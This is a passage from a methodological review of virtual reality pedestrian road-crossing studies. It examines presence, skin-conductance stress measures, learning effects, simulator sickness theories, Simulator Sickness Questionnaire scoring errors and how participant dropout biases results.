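A participant can feel that they are standing on a kerb and still know that the approaching car cannot hurt them. Presence questionnaires mostly measure the feeling of being there. In Tran and Parker's traffic experiment, people rated their general sense of being in the virtual place 5.7 out of 7, but its realism only 3.5. The realism score is low partly because of the questions, one of which asks whether the virtual world seemed more realistic than the real one.

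The two feelings diverged in the two-pedestrian experiment. Participants rated their physical presence 3.9 out of 5, higher than they rated their sense of being with another person or of having a body. Yet when a car hit an avatar, three participants described reactions ranging from no emotion to amusement. Few people would react that way to a collision on a street.

Interviews can reveal reasons that ratings don't capture. Across the two experiments, 46 of the 57 participants said they crossed much as they would in real life. Eight described real fear or caution, seven said they were more relaxed because nothing could hurt them, and four said they were more careful because they knew they were in an experiment. These counts include only people who raised each point, so others may have felt the same without mentioning it.

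The interviews therefore show that the headset influences people in opposite ways, but not which effect is larger. Participants also cannot reliably know how they would have crossed the same street in reality. Tran and Parker asked about the simulation only after discussing the eHMIs, by which time participants may have forgotten some of the experience.

Six of the seven volunteers in Qi and Menozzi's pilot found virtual collisions scary. The researchers then made the car vanish before contact, which was sensible but removed the only unpleasant consequence of a mistake. Participants who learn that the car will vanish have less reason to avoid it.

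Researchers could attach some other consequence to crossing decisions. Tran and Parker suggest rewarding safe crossings and penalising risky ones, and *Analysis of the Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Vehicles* examines how a reward affects the way people cross a virtual road. A reward gives participants a reason to care about the outcome, but researchers choose its size. If a larger penalty makes people wait for longer gaps, the critical gap depends on the penalty as well as the traffic.

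### Skin conductance on a virtual street in Toronto

People sweat slightly more when they are aroused, and sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better. Electrodes on the palm can record the change in conductance without participants having to answer any questions. The signal has a slowly changing baseline and short rises that often follow a sudden event, such as a car approaching fast.

Nazemi, Rababah and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Pedestrian Stress on Urban Streets using Electrodermal Activity Monitoring*, recorded rises in skin conductance while people walked across a virtual copy of a Toronto street. They recruited 171 participants but got no usable skin data from 46, partly because electrodes came loose as people walked and partly because some people's skin hardly responds.

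Some people also sweat much more than others, so the researchers converted the size x of each rise into the score

T = 50 + 10(x − m)/s

where m is that person's average rise and s the standard deviation of their rises. A score of 60 means that the response was one standard deviation above the person's own average.

| Place | Score compared with walking on the pavement |
|---|---|
| Waiting at the kerb | 0.9 points higher |
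| Crossing the first lane | 7.5 points higher |
| Crossing the second lane | 9.3 points higher |

People's bodies thus responded more strongly on the virtual road than beside it. Walking could explain part of the increase, because people stood still at the kerb and walked on the road. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because they also walked on the pavement to reach the kerb. Researchers could test this by having participants cross the same virtual road with no cars on it.

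Arousal could mean fear, excitement or surprise. To tell these apart, two analysts watched recordings of what each participant saw, listened to what the participant said, and labelled the cause of each response. Responses labelled "fear of accident" scored about 15 points higher than ordinary crossing. Those labelled "accident" scored only 3 points higher, which was not statistically significant. In the text of their paper, Nazemi and colleagues report differences of 22 and 20 points, which do not match their statistical model.

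The labels are also not independent of the measurements. The recordings showed the participant's skin response in one corner, so a large rise could have encouraged an analyst to choose "fear". Labels from analysts who could not see the signal would be better evidence. Some responses to accidents may have been surprise at the equipment, because the screen went black just before impact and a few people never saw the car.

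The scores can show when a person reacted most, but they are poorly suited to comparing people because each person's scores are centred on 50. Nazemi and colleagues report more stress among participants aged 55 to 65 than among those aged 18 to 24. At most, this suggests that the older group's responses during the crossing tasks stood out more from their own responses at other times.

They also found no significant difference in stress between ordinary cars and AVs. This is weak evidence that people are equally calm around both, because in early pilots 28 per cent of participants could not clearly tell the vehicles apart.

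The skin conductance results therefore support the view that most people respond to a virtual road as more than a picture. They cannot show that it feels as dangerous as a real road, because the experiment did not measure skin conductance on a real street.

### Many crossings in a row

Any sense of danger participants feel at first may fade with repetition. Schneider and Bengler list repetitive scenarios among the limitations of pedestrian simulators, and participants typically cross the same street many times in one session. Nazemi and colleagues' participants went through 12 scenarios twice each. The researchers suspect that people soon realised the cars could not harm them, but they infer this mainly from large differences between participants rather than from a change over time.

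In a longitudinal experiment, 30 people crossed in front of automated cars and lorries in two virtual reality sessions. In the second session they set off 31 per cent earlier than in the first, looked at the vehicles 59 per cent less and had 56 per cent fewer skin conductance responses.

They may have learned to trust AVs, which would also happen on a street. In Izquierdo and colleagues' field test, most participants said they felt more confident after meeting a real AV. But people may also have learned that a headset is harmless, which would not carry over to a street. The fall in skin responses fits both explanations. *'I did it because…'* (2026) reports interviews from the same experiment, in which participants watched videos of their own crossings and explained their decisions. Watching a video helps people remember what they did, but they can still give reasons that occurred to them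 only afterwards.

A comparison with real vehicles could separate the two kinds of learning. If practising in a headset made people bolder in front of virtual cars but not real ones, they would have learned about the headset.

The same experiment put some participants under time pressure. They decided about 47 per cent faster than the others, walked about 30 per cent faster and looked at the AV 91 per cent less. Pedestrians in a hurry do take more risks, but they would very rarely ignore a car almost completely on a real road. Participants had good reason to watch the clock more than the car, because they could run out of time but could not be injured in a collision. Researchers should be cautious about using the size of this effect to predict how hurried pedestrians behave in real traffic.

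### Vehicles that always yield

Participants can also learn what the vehicles will do. In *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) had 54 people cross a virtual copy of an Amsterdam street shared by pedestrians and vehicles. The AV approached at 15 km/h, began to brake 15 m away and stopped 3 m short of the participant. It yielded on every trial, although the researchers did not tell participants that it would.

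The AV had either no display, a green pedestrian symbol on its windscreen, or a green zebra crossing projected onto the road. With either display, people looked at the AV for less time, but they did not set off significantly earlier. Feng and colleagues suggest that a display could add little at such slow speeds.

Two features of the design could also explain the result. The AV always stopped, so participants had little need for a display. The displays came on only when the AV was 5.6 m away, by which time it had slowed to 10 km/h or less. The display could not have made participants set off earlier if they had already responded to the braking. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that eHMIs are useless in shared streets. It would be more informative if the AV sometimes drove on and the display appeared as soon as the AV began to brake.

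Predictable timing causes a similar problem. In Tran and Parker's traffic experiment, an AV in the near lane always yielded 13 s into the trial. Over nine trials, a participant could learn to wait for that moment instead of judging the traffic.

The vehicles in both of Tran and Parker's experiments followed a script, but several participants assumed the vehicles were reacting to them. Seven people moved closer to the road, and some waved, to see whether the AV would stop. If it stopped just then, they could easily have concluded that stepping forward had worked. When it drove on, some thought it had failed to detect them. Their later decisions, and any ratings of trust, may therefore reflect a mistaken idea of how the vehicle worked.

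### Other people on the street

Most participants in virtual reality studies cross alone, although pedestrians on real streets often watch other people. Feng and colleagues put two participants on the same virtual street, starting 4 m apart. Each saw the other as a head and shoulders. Both took a shorter path and walked more slowly than when they crossed alone.

Everyone had completed 12 crossings alone before the second person appeared, so practice or surprise could account for these changes. The comparison between the two positions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned them at random. The person further from the AV looked at it less and looked at the other pedestrian for longer, 0.18 s on average compared with 0.06 s for the person nearer the AV. The further person also took about 0.2 s longer to set off for every extra metre between the two.

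But the person further away also saw the AV from a greater distance and may have been waiting to see whether it would stop for the other pedestrian. Researchers could separate these influences by having people cross alone from each position.

Another pedestrian's behaviour seems to affect participants more than the mere presence of one. In Nazemi and colleagues' experiment, a computer-controlled pedestrian who stood at the kerb had no measurable effect on participants' skin responses. One who walked across raised their scores by 1 point, and one who ran across raised them by 3. The runner shocked some participants enough that they said so aloud. Even the 3-point rise is well below the 7 to 9 points associated with being on the road.

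Adding a second pedestrian also reveals a weakness in eHMIs that cannot be found in a solo experiment. In Tran and Parker's two-pedestrian experiment, the AV sometimes stopped for one person and not the other, and its behaviour confused 15 of the 25 participants. One asked, "Why did the vehicle stop for someone else and not for me?" A display that tells pedestrians to walk may be clear to someone alone at the kerb, but two people standing 10 m apart also need to know which of them it is for.

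## How simulator sickness arises, is measured and how common it is

Virtual crossing studies give some participants simulator sickness, with symptoms that include nausea, sweating, headache, tired eyes, blurred vision and dizziness. Most participants have mild symptoms or none, but a few have to take the headset off. *Exploring Simulation Sickness in Virtual Reality Pedestrian Scenarios* (Abu Selo, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of symptoms lasting up to 12 hours, so it makes sense to ask participants how they plan to get home.

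### Why a simulated street can make people ill

Reason and Brand proposed the most widely cited explanation, that simulator sickness arises from a conflict between the senses. People sense their own movement through their eyes, the balance organs of the inner ear, and their muscles and joints. On a real pavement these signals agree. Someone who stands still and crosses a virtual road with a hand controller sees the street move past, but their inner ear registers no movement. According to the theory, people become ill when the combination of signals differs from what they have learned to expect.

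Such a conflict can arise when the picture lags behind the participant's head movements. If a participant turns their head at 90 degrees per second and the picture lags by 40 ms, the street is 3.6 degrees out of place during the turn. Abu Selo and colleagues cite work by DiZio and Lackner in which delays of more than 40 ms led to sickness and loss of balance, and 28 per cent of participants withdrew when the delay was 254 ms. At that delay, the same head turn puts the street about 23 degrees out of place.

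Another explanation, the postural instability theory, is that people become ill when they struggle to keep their balance, and that naturally unsteady people are more susceptible. *An EEG-based Experiment on VR Sickness and Postural Instability While Walking* (2023) describes an experiment in which people walked in a headset while the software exaggerated their movement more and more. Those who became ill differed in postural stability from those who did not, although their gait was similar. Their brain activity also showed a change that earlier research had linked to the effort to stay balanced. But feeling ill can make people unsteady, so measurements taken during the walk cannot show which came first.

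Tirado Cortes, Chi and colleagues, in *Kinematic Sickness*, avoided this problem by recording how people walked before they put on a headset. The up-and-down movement of a person's centre of mass showed promise for identifying who would be susceptible. This supports a link between walking style and sickness, but walking style may not be what triggers the sickness.

Comparing people who sit with people who stand is more informative, because it is much easier to stay balanced while sitting. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* (Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues, 2020) lists an experiment by Merhi and colleagues in which people played a video game in a headset. Everyone who stood had to stop because of sickness, compared with 59 per cent of those who sat. Standing thus seems to make sickness worse, as the postural theory predicts. But a conflict between the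 senses more easily explains why most of the seated players also had to stop, since they were hardly at risk of falling. Supporters of the postural theory could reply that seated people still have to steady their heads.

The effects of changing the picture are also consistent with both theories. *Visual Factors in Cybersickness* (2025), a meta-analysis of 97 studies, found that people became less ill when researchers hid the edges of the view or added a background that moved independently of the scene. Oscillating scenes and motion in several directions made them more ill. Movement at the edge of the view gives people a strong impression that they are moving and also makes them sway. Researchers could test the theories against each other by showing everyone the same mismatched picture and letting only half of the participants hold a handrail.

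Neither remedy suits a crossing study well. Cars approach from the side, so hiding the edges of the view could hide them, and a fixed grid or frame would look odd on a street.

### Scoring the questionnaire

Researchers usually measure sickness with the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire (SSQ), which Kennedy and colleagues published in 1993. Participants rate 16 symptoms from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The ratings are grouped into three subscales: nausea, oculomotor symptoms (such as eye strain and headache) and disorientation (such as dizziness and vertigo). Each subscale sums the ratings of seven symptoms, so five of the 16 count twice. Blurred vision, for example, counts towards both the oculomotor and disorientation subscales.

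If N, O and D are the raw sums of the three subscales, the scores are

Nausea = 9.54 × N
Oculomotor = 7.58 × O
Disorientation = 13.92 × D
Total = 3.74 × (N + O + D)

For a participant with raw sums of 2, 3 and 2, this gives:

| | Raw sum | Weight | Score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 2 | 9.54 | 19.1 | 200.3 |
| Oculomotor | 3 | 7.58 | 22.7 | 159.2 |
| Disorientation | 2 | 13.92 | 27.8 | 292.3 |
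| Total | 7 | 3.74 | 26.2 | 235.6 |

This participant may not feel very ill. Four slight symptoms (general discomfort, difficulty concentrating, blurred vision and dizziness) are enough to produce these sums, because the first three count twice. Yet Saredakis and colleagues cite guidance from Kennedy's group that a total of 10 to 15 indicates significant symptoms, 15 to 20 is a cause for concern, and above 20 indicates a problem simulator.

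The weights also make it hard to compare one kind of symptom with another. Across the studies that Saredakis and colleagues pooled, disorientation had the highest average score (23.5), followed by oculomotor symptoms (17.1) and nausea (16.7). Dividing each score by its weight gives raw sums of 1.7 for disorientation, 2.3 for oculomotor symptoms and 1.8 for nausea, so participants rated oculomotor symptoms highest. Disorientation comes first in the weighted scores only because its weight is the largest, almost twice that of oculomotor symptoms. The weighted scores therefore don't support the conclusion, common among researchers, that headsets mainly cause disorientation.

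Researchers also make arithmetic mistakes. Some multiply the weighted subscale scores, instead of the raw sums, by 3.74. In the example above, this would give a total of 260.5, which is higher than the scale allows. Others average the 16 ratings and report a number between 0 and 3. In the doctoral thesis *Whole-body Movement in Virtual Reality*, Van Gemert (2023) describes asking researchers for their original data and receiving it for 26 papers. The recalculated scores did not match the published ones for nine of them.

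### Does walking cause less sickness?

When someone takes a 70 cm step and the view shifts by 70 cm in the virtual street, their eyes, legs and inner ear signal the same movement. Conflict theory therefore predicts less sickness from walking at a matched scale than from steering with a controller. If the software doubles the movement, as in Qi and Menozzi's experiment, the same step carries the participant 140 cm along the virtual street, so they see twice as much movement as they feel.

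A treadmill is an intermediate case because the legs move but the body stays in one place. The inner ear responds to acceleration, not steady speed, so walking steadily on a treadmill should feel much like walking steadily along a street. Sensory conflict should arise mainly when people start, stop or turn, which pedestrians often do when they cross a road.

The most relevant check is *Sicknificant Steps* (2024), a meta-analysis by van Gemert and three colleagues of 96 papers in which people physically walked in a headset. The version in van Gemert's thesis gives these average SSQ totals:

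| Condition | Average total | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before entering virtual reality | 7.5 | 6.2 to 8.8 |
| Walking with a stop to turn around at the edge of the room | 13.2 | 9.4 to 17.0 |
| Walking at a matched scale | 16.0 | 14.0 to 18.0 |
| Walking while the software gradually turns the scene | 20.6 | 17.6 to 23.6 |
| Walking with scaled movement | 25.7 | 20.6 to 30.8 |

Average sickness was lower with matched walking than when the scene turned or the software scaled people's movement, as conflict theory predicts. Among the walking methods, the average was lowest in studies where people stopped at the edge of the room and turned around while the software froze or rotated the scene. Conflict theory does not predict this, because the method briefly breaks the match, but its confidence interval overlaps widely with that for matched walking, so the difference may be due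 to chance. Sickness was highest when the software scaled people's movement. Within a single study by Selzer and colleagues, scores also rose with each increase in scale, from 1.5 to 3 times the real movement. However, Cmentowski and colleagues multiplied movement by up to 30 but blocked most of the visible motion with a virtual tunnel, and their participants had lower scores than those in most of the other scaled-walking conditions. This fits conflict theory, because people who see less of the exaggerated motion experience less conflict between what they see and what their bodies feel.

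The averages are less certain than their narrow confidence intervals suggest. Many participants tried several ways of walking in one session, so sickness from one condition could carry over into the next. Only six of the 25 measurements of scaled walking were free of this problem. The studies also varied so much that a new experiment with matched walking could plausibly find an average between 6 and 26.

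Walking leaves some conflict even when the virtual movement matches the real movement. Van Gemert cites evidence that matched movement may cause more sickness than slightly enlarged virtual movement, because people in a headset underestimate distances and their own speed, so a correctly scaled step can seem too short.

Van Gemert's analysis excludes treadmills and has no controller group, so it cannot show whether walking causes less sickness than either. Saredakis and colleagues found average total sickness scores of 32.5 for controllers, 28.0 for staying in one place and 17.0 for walking. However, their walking group includes treadmills and walking on the spot. Many of the controller studies also used games, which caused more sickness than calm scenery, so part of the difference may come from what people were doing rather than how they moved.

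An experiment by Llorach and colleagues, listed in the same review, is better evidence because both groups explored the same kind of scenery. The 55 people who used a game controller had an average total score of 32.3, and 13 per cent of them dropped out. The 61 who walked averaged 15.9, and none dropped out.

In two treadmill studies of gait and balance in the review, average total sickness scores were only 5.9 to 8.3, well below the average for matched walking. The scenes were calm and the researchers may have designed them to avoid sickness, so these scores do not prove that treadmills cause less sickness than open floor. But they fit the idea that steady walking on a treadmill causes little sensory conflict. A crossing study with sudden stops at the kerb would be a harder test of that idea.

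### What an SSQ score can hide

Kennedy's group developed the questionnaire with military personnel in flight simulators. Pilots are used to unusual motion and have a professional reason not to complain, so the threshold of 20 may be a poor standard for students or retired people in a headset. Bimberg, Weissker and Kulik (2020), in *On the Usage of the Simulator Sickness Questionnaire for Virtual Reality Research*, doubt that the scores work as an absolute measure. They also warn that researchers use the questionnaire in such different ways that even rough comparisons between studies are unreliable.

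The SSQ covers eye strain but does not distinguish strain caused by moving scenery from strain caused by the headset's fixed focus. It has no item for a heavy headset or pressure on the face, so a headache caused by a tight strap is counted as simulator sickness. Discomfort from wearing the headset may be more common than nausea. In a study of 200 people by Kwon and colleagues, described by van Gemert, 11 per cent found the equipment uncomfortable to wear, while 6.5 per cent reported slight nausea and dizziness. Researchers have developed questionnaires for headsets, but few studies use them.

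Participants do not always understand the questionnaire items. Some people in the study by Selzer and colleagues could not tell difficulty focusing from difficulty concentrating, or did not know what "fullness of head" meant. In a study by Pastel and colleagues, also in van Gemert's review, the average total score was 19.5 although no participant complained of symptoms.

Many studies give the questionnaire only at the end, so they cannot separate the effect of the headset from a headache or tiredness that participants arrived with. The average score of 7.5 before exposure corresponds to a raw sum of 2, or one slight symptom that counts twice. Subtracting this score from the average for matched walking would cut that average roughly in half, to 8.5. The true starting level may be somewhat lower, because some researchers repeated the "before" questionnaire between conditions, after participants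 had already used the headset.

Measuring each person before and after exposure would provide a baseline, but van Gemert points out that Kennedy and colleagues intended the SSQ only for use after exposure, with people who had no symptoms beforehand. Filling it in beforehand could also make participants watch for symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. A short check of how people feel on arrival still seems better than no baseline, particularly when a study reports an average SSQ score of 10 or 15.

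Average sickness scores hide large differences between people. In an earlier experiment, Tirado Cortes and colleagues magnified walking movement by up to ten times. Unaffected participants had total sickness scores of at most 28, while those who became ill scored between 30 and 80. When Schmitz and colleagues made the scene turn faster, totals ranged from 2.5 to 222, and the average of 48.9 described neither the people who felt well nor those who were very ill. Reporting the median and the number of people who had to stop would be more useful.

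### How many people have to stop?

Saredakis and colleagues found that an average of 15.6 per cent of participants dropped out because of sickness in the 46 experiments that reported a figure. At that rate, a crossing study that recruits 60 people would lose about nine.

That figure is probably too high for most crossing studies. The review left out experiments that reported no dropout figure, and researchers may not think to mention dropouts when there are none. Some of the included experiments also set out to make people ill, and their average SSQ total was 35.3, compared with 23.8 for the rest. The eight experiments that involved some form of walking and reported dropouts had an average dropout rate of about 8 per cent. Several of these had only 10 to 20 participants, so that average is rough too.

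Newer headsets have better screens and tracking, and they generally make people less sick than older ones do. But some symptoms are just as strong as in older headsets, and better hardware does not reliably help when the content itself causes sickness. Saredakis and colleagues list an experiment by Guna and colleagues in which 26 people watched an action video in several headsets. The average total sickness score was 34.0 with the first developer version of the Oculus Rift, 41.3 with the second and 35.8 with the later consumer version.

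The averages for walking have not changed much either. Van Gemert's figure of 16.0, from papers published between 2016 and 2022, is close to the 17.0 in the earlier review, although the two reviews define walking differently. People also still drop out, including 25 of 140 participants in a study from this period by Paris and colleagues. Participants in that study explored a large virtual space either by walking on the spot or by turning around whenever they reached the edge of the room, which involves more turning than a typical crossing study.

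### Sickness on virtual streets

Deb, Carruth and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy of Virtual Reality in Pedestrian Safety Research*, report that about 11 per cent of their participants became ill and withdrew, one of the higher dropout rates among pedestrian studies. Participants wore an HTC Vive and walked across a 5.5 m junction with traffic lights in 60 trials.

Saredakis and colleagues give the dropout rate for this study as 15 per cent and list data for 21 people. In such a small sample, 11 per cent is only two or three people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent. The average SSQ total was low, at 14.1, even though a noticeable number of people withdrew.

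Fewer participants withdrew from later pedestrian studies. Van Gemert describes a crossing study by a different team, also led by a Wang, in which four children and one adolescent out of 193 participants (2.6 per cent) withdrew. In a study by Bindschädel and colleagues, four participants reported mild discomfort or dizziness. Pala and colleagues measured sickness before and after participants crossed virtual streets, and the average total score rose by only about 6 points. This change is more informative than a score taken only at the end because it excludes symptoms participants already had.

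Abu Selo and colleagues focused on sickness. They had 70 people in Qatar walk over a virtual zebra crossing and 75 others walk along a virtual pavement while e-scooters and cyclists approached. The average SSQ total was 14.4 at the crossing and 17.1 on the pavement. The researchers saw no signs of sickness in anyone, which suggests that scores of this size mostly reflect slight symptoms.

They suggest that the pavement caused more sickness because people walked further, with constant visual motion and a wall on one side. That is plausible, but the two groups were different people and filled in the questionnaire only afterwards, so some of the 2.7-point gap may have existed from the start. The gap is also smaller than the amount that one slight symptom, counted on a single subscale, adds to a person's score.

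People who found the scene realistic also reported fewer symptoms. Abu Selo and colleagues conclude that more realistic scenes could reduce sickness, but feeling dizzy could also lead people to rate a scene as less realistic.

### Is there a safe length for a session?

Zou and colleagues' participants said they became dizzy after 17 minutes, but this figure is a weak basis for limiting session length. They gave their estimates only after the experiment, and people are poor at remembering when a gradual symptom began. They also walked fast and ran, which most crossing studies do not require. The spread of their estimates was only 2.8 minutes. If that is a standard deviation, the answers were remarkably similar for so many people of different ages. Participants may have remembered a shared event, such as a break or a change of task, and assumed their dizziness started then.

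A large experiment by Stanney and colleagues, which Saredakis and colleagues list, measured sickness after sessions of different lengths, with 240 people in each group:

| Time in the headset | Average SSQ total |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20.0 |
| 30 minutes | 25.7 |
| 45 minutes | 29.1 |
| 60 minutes | 32.1 |

Sickness increased gradually, and participants already had symptoms after 15 minutes. They used controllers, so participants who walk would probably have lower scores, but there is little reason to expect their symptoms to start suddenly at 17 minutes. A researcher planning a crossing study would do better to schedule short blocks with breaks and ask participants how they feel after each block.

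### A score of 164.5 without notable discomfort

A recent study of automated shuttles reports an average SSQ total so high that it almost certainly contains a scoring error. In *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (Li, Feng and Krueger, 2026), 51 people walked through a virtual shopping street in Delft while one or two shuttles approached at 15 km/h from different angles. They walked at a matched scale in a 10 by 5 m room. The team gave each person only 12 of the 36 possible scenarios to limit fatigue and sickness.

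Nobody withdrew because of sickness and, according to the researchers, nobody reported notable discomfort. Yet the average SSQ total was 164.54 (SD 175.30), higher than the 157 someone would score by rating all 16 symptoms as moderate.

The standard deviation is impossible on the normal scale, which runs from 0 to 235.6. Even if half of the people scored 0 and the other half scored 235.6, which would give the greatest possible variation, the standard deviation for a sample of this size would be only about 119. At least some of the individual totals must therefore have been above the questionnaire's maximum.

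The subscale scores make it possible to calculate what the total should have been:

| Subscale | Published average | Weight | Raw sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 14.74 | 9.54 | 1.55 |
| Oculomotor | 17.09 | 7.58 | 2.25 |
| Disorientation | 35.48 | 13.92 | 2.55 |

The raw sums add up to 6.35, which multiplied by 3.74 gives a total of 23.7. The same calculation for Deb and colleagues' subscale scores gives 14.07, matching the total listed for their study. Multiplying the weighted scores by 3.74, a common mistake, would have given about 252 for the shuttle study, so it does not explain the published figure. The error cannot be identified without the original ratings.

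An average of 23.7 fits the researchers' description of their participants much better, because about four slight symptoms are enough to produce it. It is still higher than the average of 16.0 for matched walking. Li and colleagues suggest that participants felt disoriented because they had to turn around repeatedly between trials. The weight of 13.92 exaggerates how far disorientation exceeded the other symptoms, but the raw disorientation sum of 2.55 is also well above the 1.7 in Saredakis and colleagues' pooled data, so the turning may have had an effect. Participants would need to turn around less often if they crossed back in the opposite direction for the next trial.

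## Who drops out and what that does to the results

The results of a crossing study describe only the people whose data are analysed. People prone to simulator sickness are less likely to be among them, because they may not volunteer, may fail the screening or may have to stop partway through. If they would have crossed differently from the people who remain, the averages will be wrong even when every measurement is accurate.

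### From recruitment to analysis

Researchers have to warn volunteers that a headset can cause nausea, so people who get sick in cars have good reason not to sign up, and the study has no record of those who stay away. *You're Making Me Sick* (MacArthur, Grinberg and colleagues, 2021), a review of 71 publications on gender and sickness in virtual reality, cites a concern raised by Flanagan and colleagues that people susceptible to motion sickness may exclude themselves from the research.

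Many researchers then screen the volunteers. For their port study, Che and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being susceptible to motion sickness. In *Virtual Reality Is Sexist*, Stanney, Fidopiastis and Foster (2020) sent home anyone who scored above 12 on the SSQ before the experiment began. Two slight symptoms can be enough to exceed that score.

Screening out people prone to motion sickness protects them. In one study that MacArthur and colleagues reviewed, a woman with a long history of motion sickness vomited three times after leaving the virtual environment and needed two or three days to recover. But port workers who get carsick also have to cross in front of automated trucks, and researchers who exclude such people cannot learn how they cross.

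Studies then lose more participants during and after the session, and sickness is only one cause. *Comfort and Sickness while Virtually Aboard an Autonomous Telepresence Robot* (2021) describes an experiment with 45 people, of whom the researchers analysed 36. Three of the other nine had quit because they felt ill, and six had severe symptoms before starting, technical failures or unfinished questionnaires. The dropout rate from sickness was therefore 7 per cent, but the analysis excluded 20 per cent of the sample.

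Other papers give less detail. Siriwardena, Aboelrous and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual Reality-Simulated Interaction Between Micro-Mobility Vehicles and Pedestrians*, studied how people walk when an e-scooter approaches. They accepted only students who could tolerate virtual reality. Twenty took part, but the researchers analysed the walking of only 12 and the knee movements of only six. They describe the other datasets as incomplete or unsuitable and do not mention sickness. They asked participants about dizziness and discomfort afterwards but do not report the answers. Sickness may have played no part, since each scene lasted only five seconds, but the paper does not report enough to rule it out.

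Kalatian and Farooq (2020), in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, tested an unusually varied sample of 180 people at places around Toronto, including a university, a library and a summer school. Twenty children and older people did not complete any task. Some children treated the headset as a game and lost interest. Some older people found it uncomfortable, could not walk without an aid, or felt nauseated and tired.

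In Kalatian and Farooq's study, the 113 adults who completed at least one task should have produced 3,390 crossings, but only 2,291 remained for analysis. Motion sickness was a major reason, and some participants did not follow the instructions. The researchers also removed crossings with a safety margin below 1.5 s, because they wanted to study safe crossings. This makes the sample look more cautious, although the loss of people who felt ill may make it look bolder. Kalatian and Farooq do not report how many crossings each cause removed, so the net effect is unknown.

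Some researchers replace people who drop out with others of similar age and background. The final sample then has the planned size and looks complete, but it contains a higher proportion of people who tolerate a headset than the original sample did. MacArthur and colleagues also describe a study in which the researchers decided to recruit only men because so many women had dropped out.

### How far missing people can shift an average

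Let p be the share of people who drop out, C the average of those who complete the study and D the average that the dropouts would have had. The average for the full sample is

M = (1 − p)C + pD

so the error from analysing only the completers is

C − M = p(C − D)

Dropout causes a large error only if many people leave and they differ greatly from those who stay. Researchers rarely know how the people who left would have crossed, but suppose they would have needed gaps 1.5 s longer than completers do. At the pooled headset dropout rate of 15.6 per cent, the estimated average gap would be 0.156 × 1.5 = 0.23 s too short. If completers need 4.5 s on average, the full sample would need 4.73 s.

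| Dropout rate | Where it comes from | Error if dropouts need 1.5 s more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | A crossing study of 193 people | 0.04 s |
| 8% | Headset experiments with some form of walking | 0.12 s |
| 15.6% | Headset experiments of all kinds | 0.23 s |
| 44% | Older people in a driving simulator | 0.66 s |

In a typical crossing study with young adults, dropout probably causes less error than the simulator itself. Schneider and colleagues found that critical gaps measured in a headset and on a test track differed by about 0.6 s. In a study of older people, however, dropout could cause as much error as the simulator.

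Published dropout rates also understate p, because they leave out people who never started. If researchers screen out 20 of 100 volunteers and eight of the remaining 80 withdraw, they report a dropout rate of 10 per cent, although 28 per cent of the volunteers are missing. With the same assumed difference of 1.5 s, the error is 0.42 s instead of 0.15 s.

Some indirect evidence suggests that dropouts might be more cautious. In one of Kalatian and Farooq's models, people over 50 were about 16 per cent less likely to start crossing at any given moment than comparable participants, though this was only marginally significant. People who had used virtual reality before waited less. If older people and people new to virtual reality also withdraw more often, the results will make pedestrians look bolder than they are. But age and experience only roughly indicate how people who feel ill would cross.

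Dropout biases comparisons between conditions less when each person experiences all of them. If a light makes everyone set off 0.5 s earlier, losing the slowest people does not change its measured effect. If the light would have made the dropouts set off only 0.2 s earlier, losing 15.6 per cent of the sample would exaggerate its average benefit by about 0.05 s.

Comparisons between groups are more vulnerable to dropout. With dropout rates of 44 per cent among older people and 13 per cent among younger ones, the same assumed difference of 1.5 s between people who drop out and people who finish would shorten the estimated gap by 0.66 s for the older group and 0.20 s for the younger. An age difference of 0.46 s could disappear from the results because cautious older people had dropped out.

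### Do older people drop out more often?

The 44 per cent comes from Ramkhalawansingh, Keshavarz and colleagues (2016), in *Age Differences in Visual-Auditory Self-Motion Perception during a Simulated Driving Task*. Fourteen of the 32 people aged 65 or over withdrew because of sickness, as did three of the 23 younger adults. The paper gives the older group's rate as 50 per cent, which does not match these counts.

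The dropouts also affected the experiment's main comparison, between people randomly assigned to drive with sound and those assigned to drive without it. Although seven older people withdrew from each group, the older drivers who remained were 74.5 years old on average without sound and 66.8 with it. The researchers do not expect this age gap to have distorted their findings, but with eight people in each group they could not easily check.

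Driving simulators may be a poor guide to crossing studies because they create a much stronger conflict between the senses. These participants sat in front of a screen that filled 240 degrees of their view and drove at 80 km/h for at least 25 minutes, or about 33 km. The tightest bend had a radius of 400 m. On a real road, a driver taking that bend at 80 km/h would feel a sideways force of about an eighth of their weight, but the participants saw the road turn without feeling that force.

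By contrast, in *Evaluation of an assistance system supporting older pedestrians' road crossing* (Wiczorek and Protzak, 2022), people aged 65 to 83 walked along a 10 m track with a virtual street 36 times. They covered all 360 m on foot, which involves much less sensory conflict.

Most headset studies suggest that older people cope well. Saredakis and colleagues found an average SSQ total of 14.3 in older samples and 28.4 in younger ones. But the older group included only 64 people from four studies, and a sample counted as older if its average age was at least 35. Three of the four studies also showed calm scenery. In *Influence of body visualization in VR during the execution of motoric tasks*, older participants scored below 20 and younger ones 24.6. *Applicability of an immersive virtual reality system to assess egocentric orientation* reports very little sickness among 43 older adults,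 19 of whom had mild cognitive impairment.

Cycling in a headset is a harder test than walking in one, because the bicycle stays in place. Even so, people aged 65 or over reported only minor symptoms in *Development of an 360-degree virtual reality video-based immersive cycle training system*. *Cycling and Spatial Navigation in an Enriched, Immersive 3D Virtual Park Environment* found such cycling feasible for younger and older adults.

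Other results suggest instead that older people may be more prone to sickness. *Influence of Normal Aging and Multisensory Data Fusion on Cybersickness* explains that older people take longer to process conflicting signals from their senses and may adapt less well to a headset. In *Mitigating Cybersickness in Virtual Reality Systems through Foveated Depth-of-Field Blur*, participants over 26 felt sicker than younger ones in two of three display conditions, though only 18 people took part.

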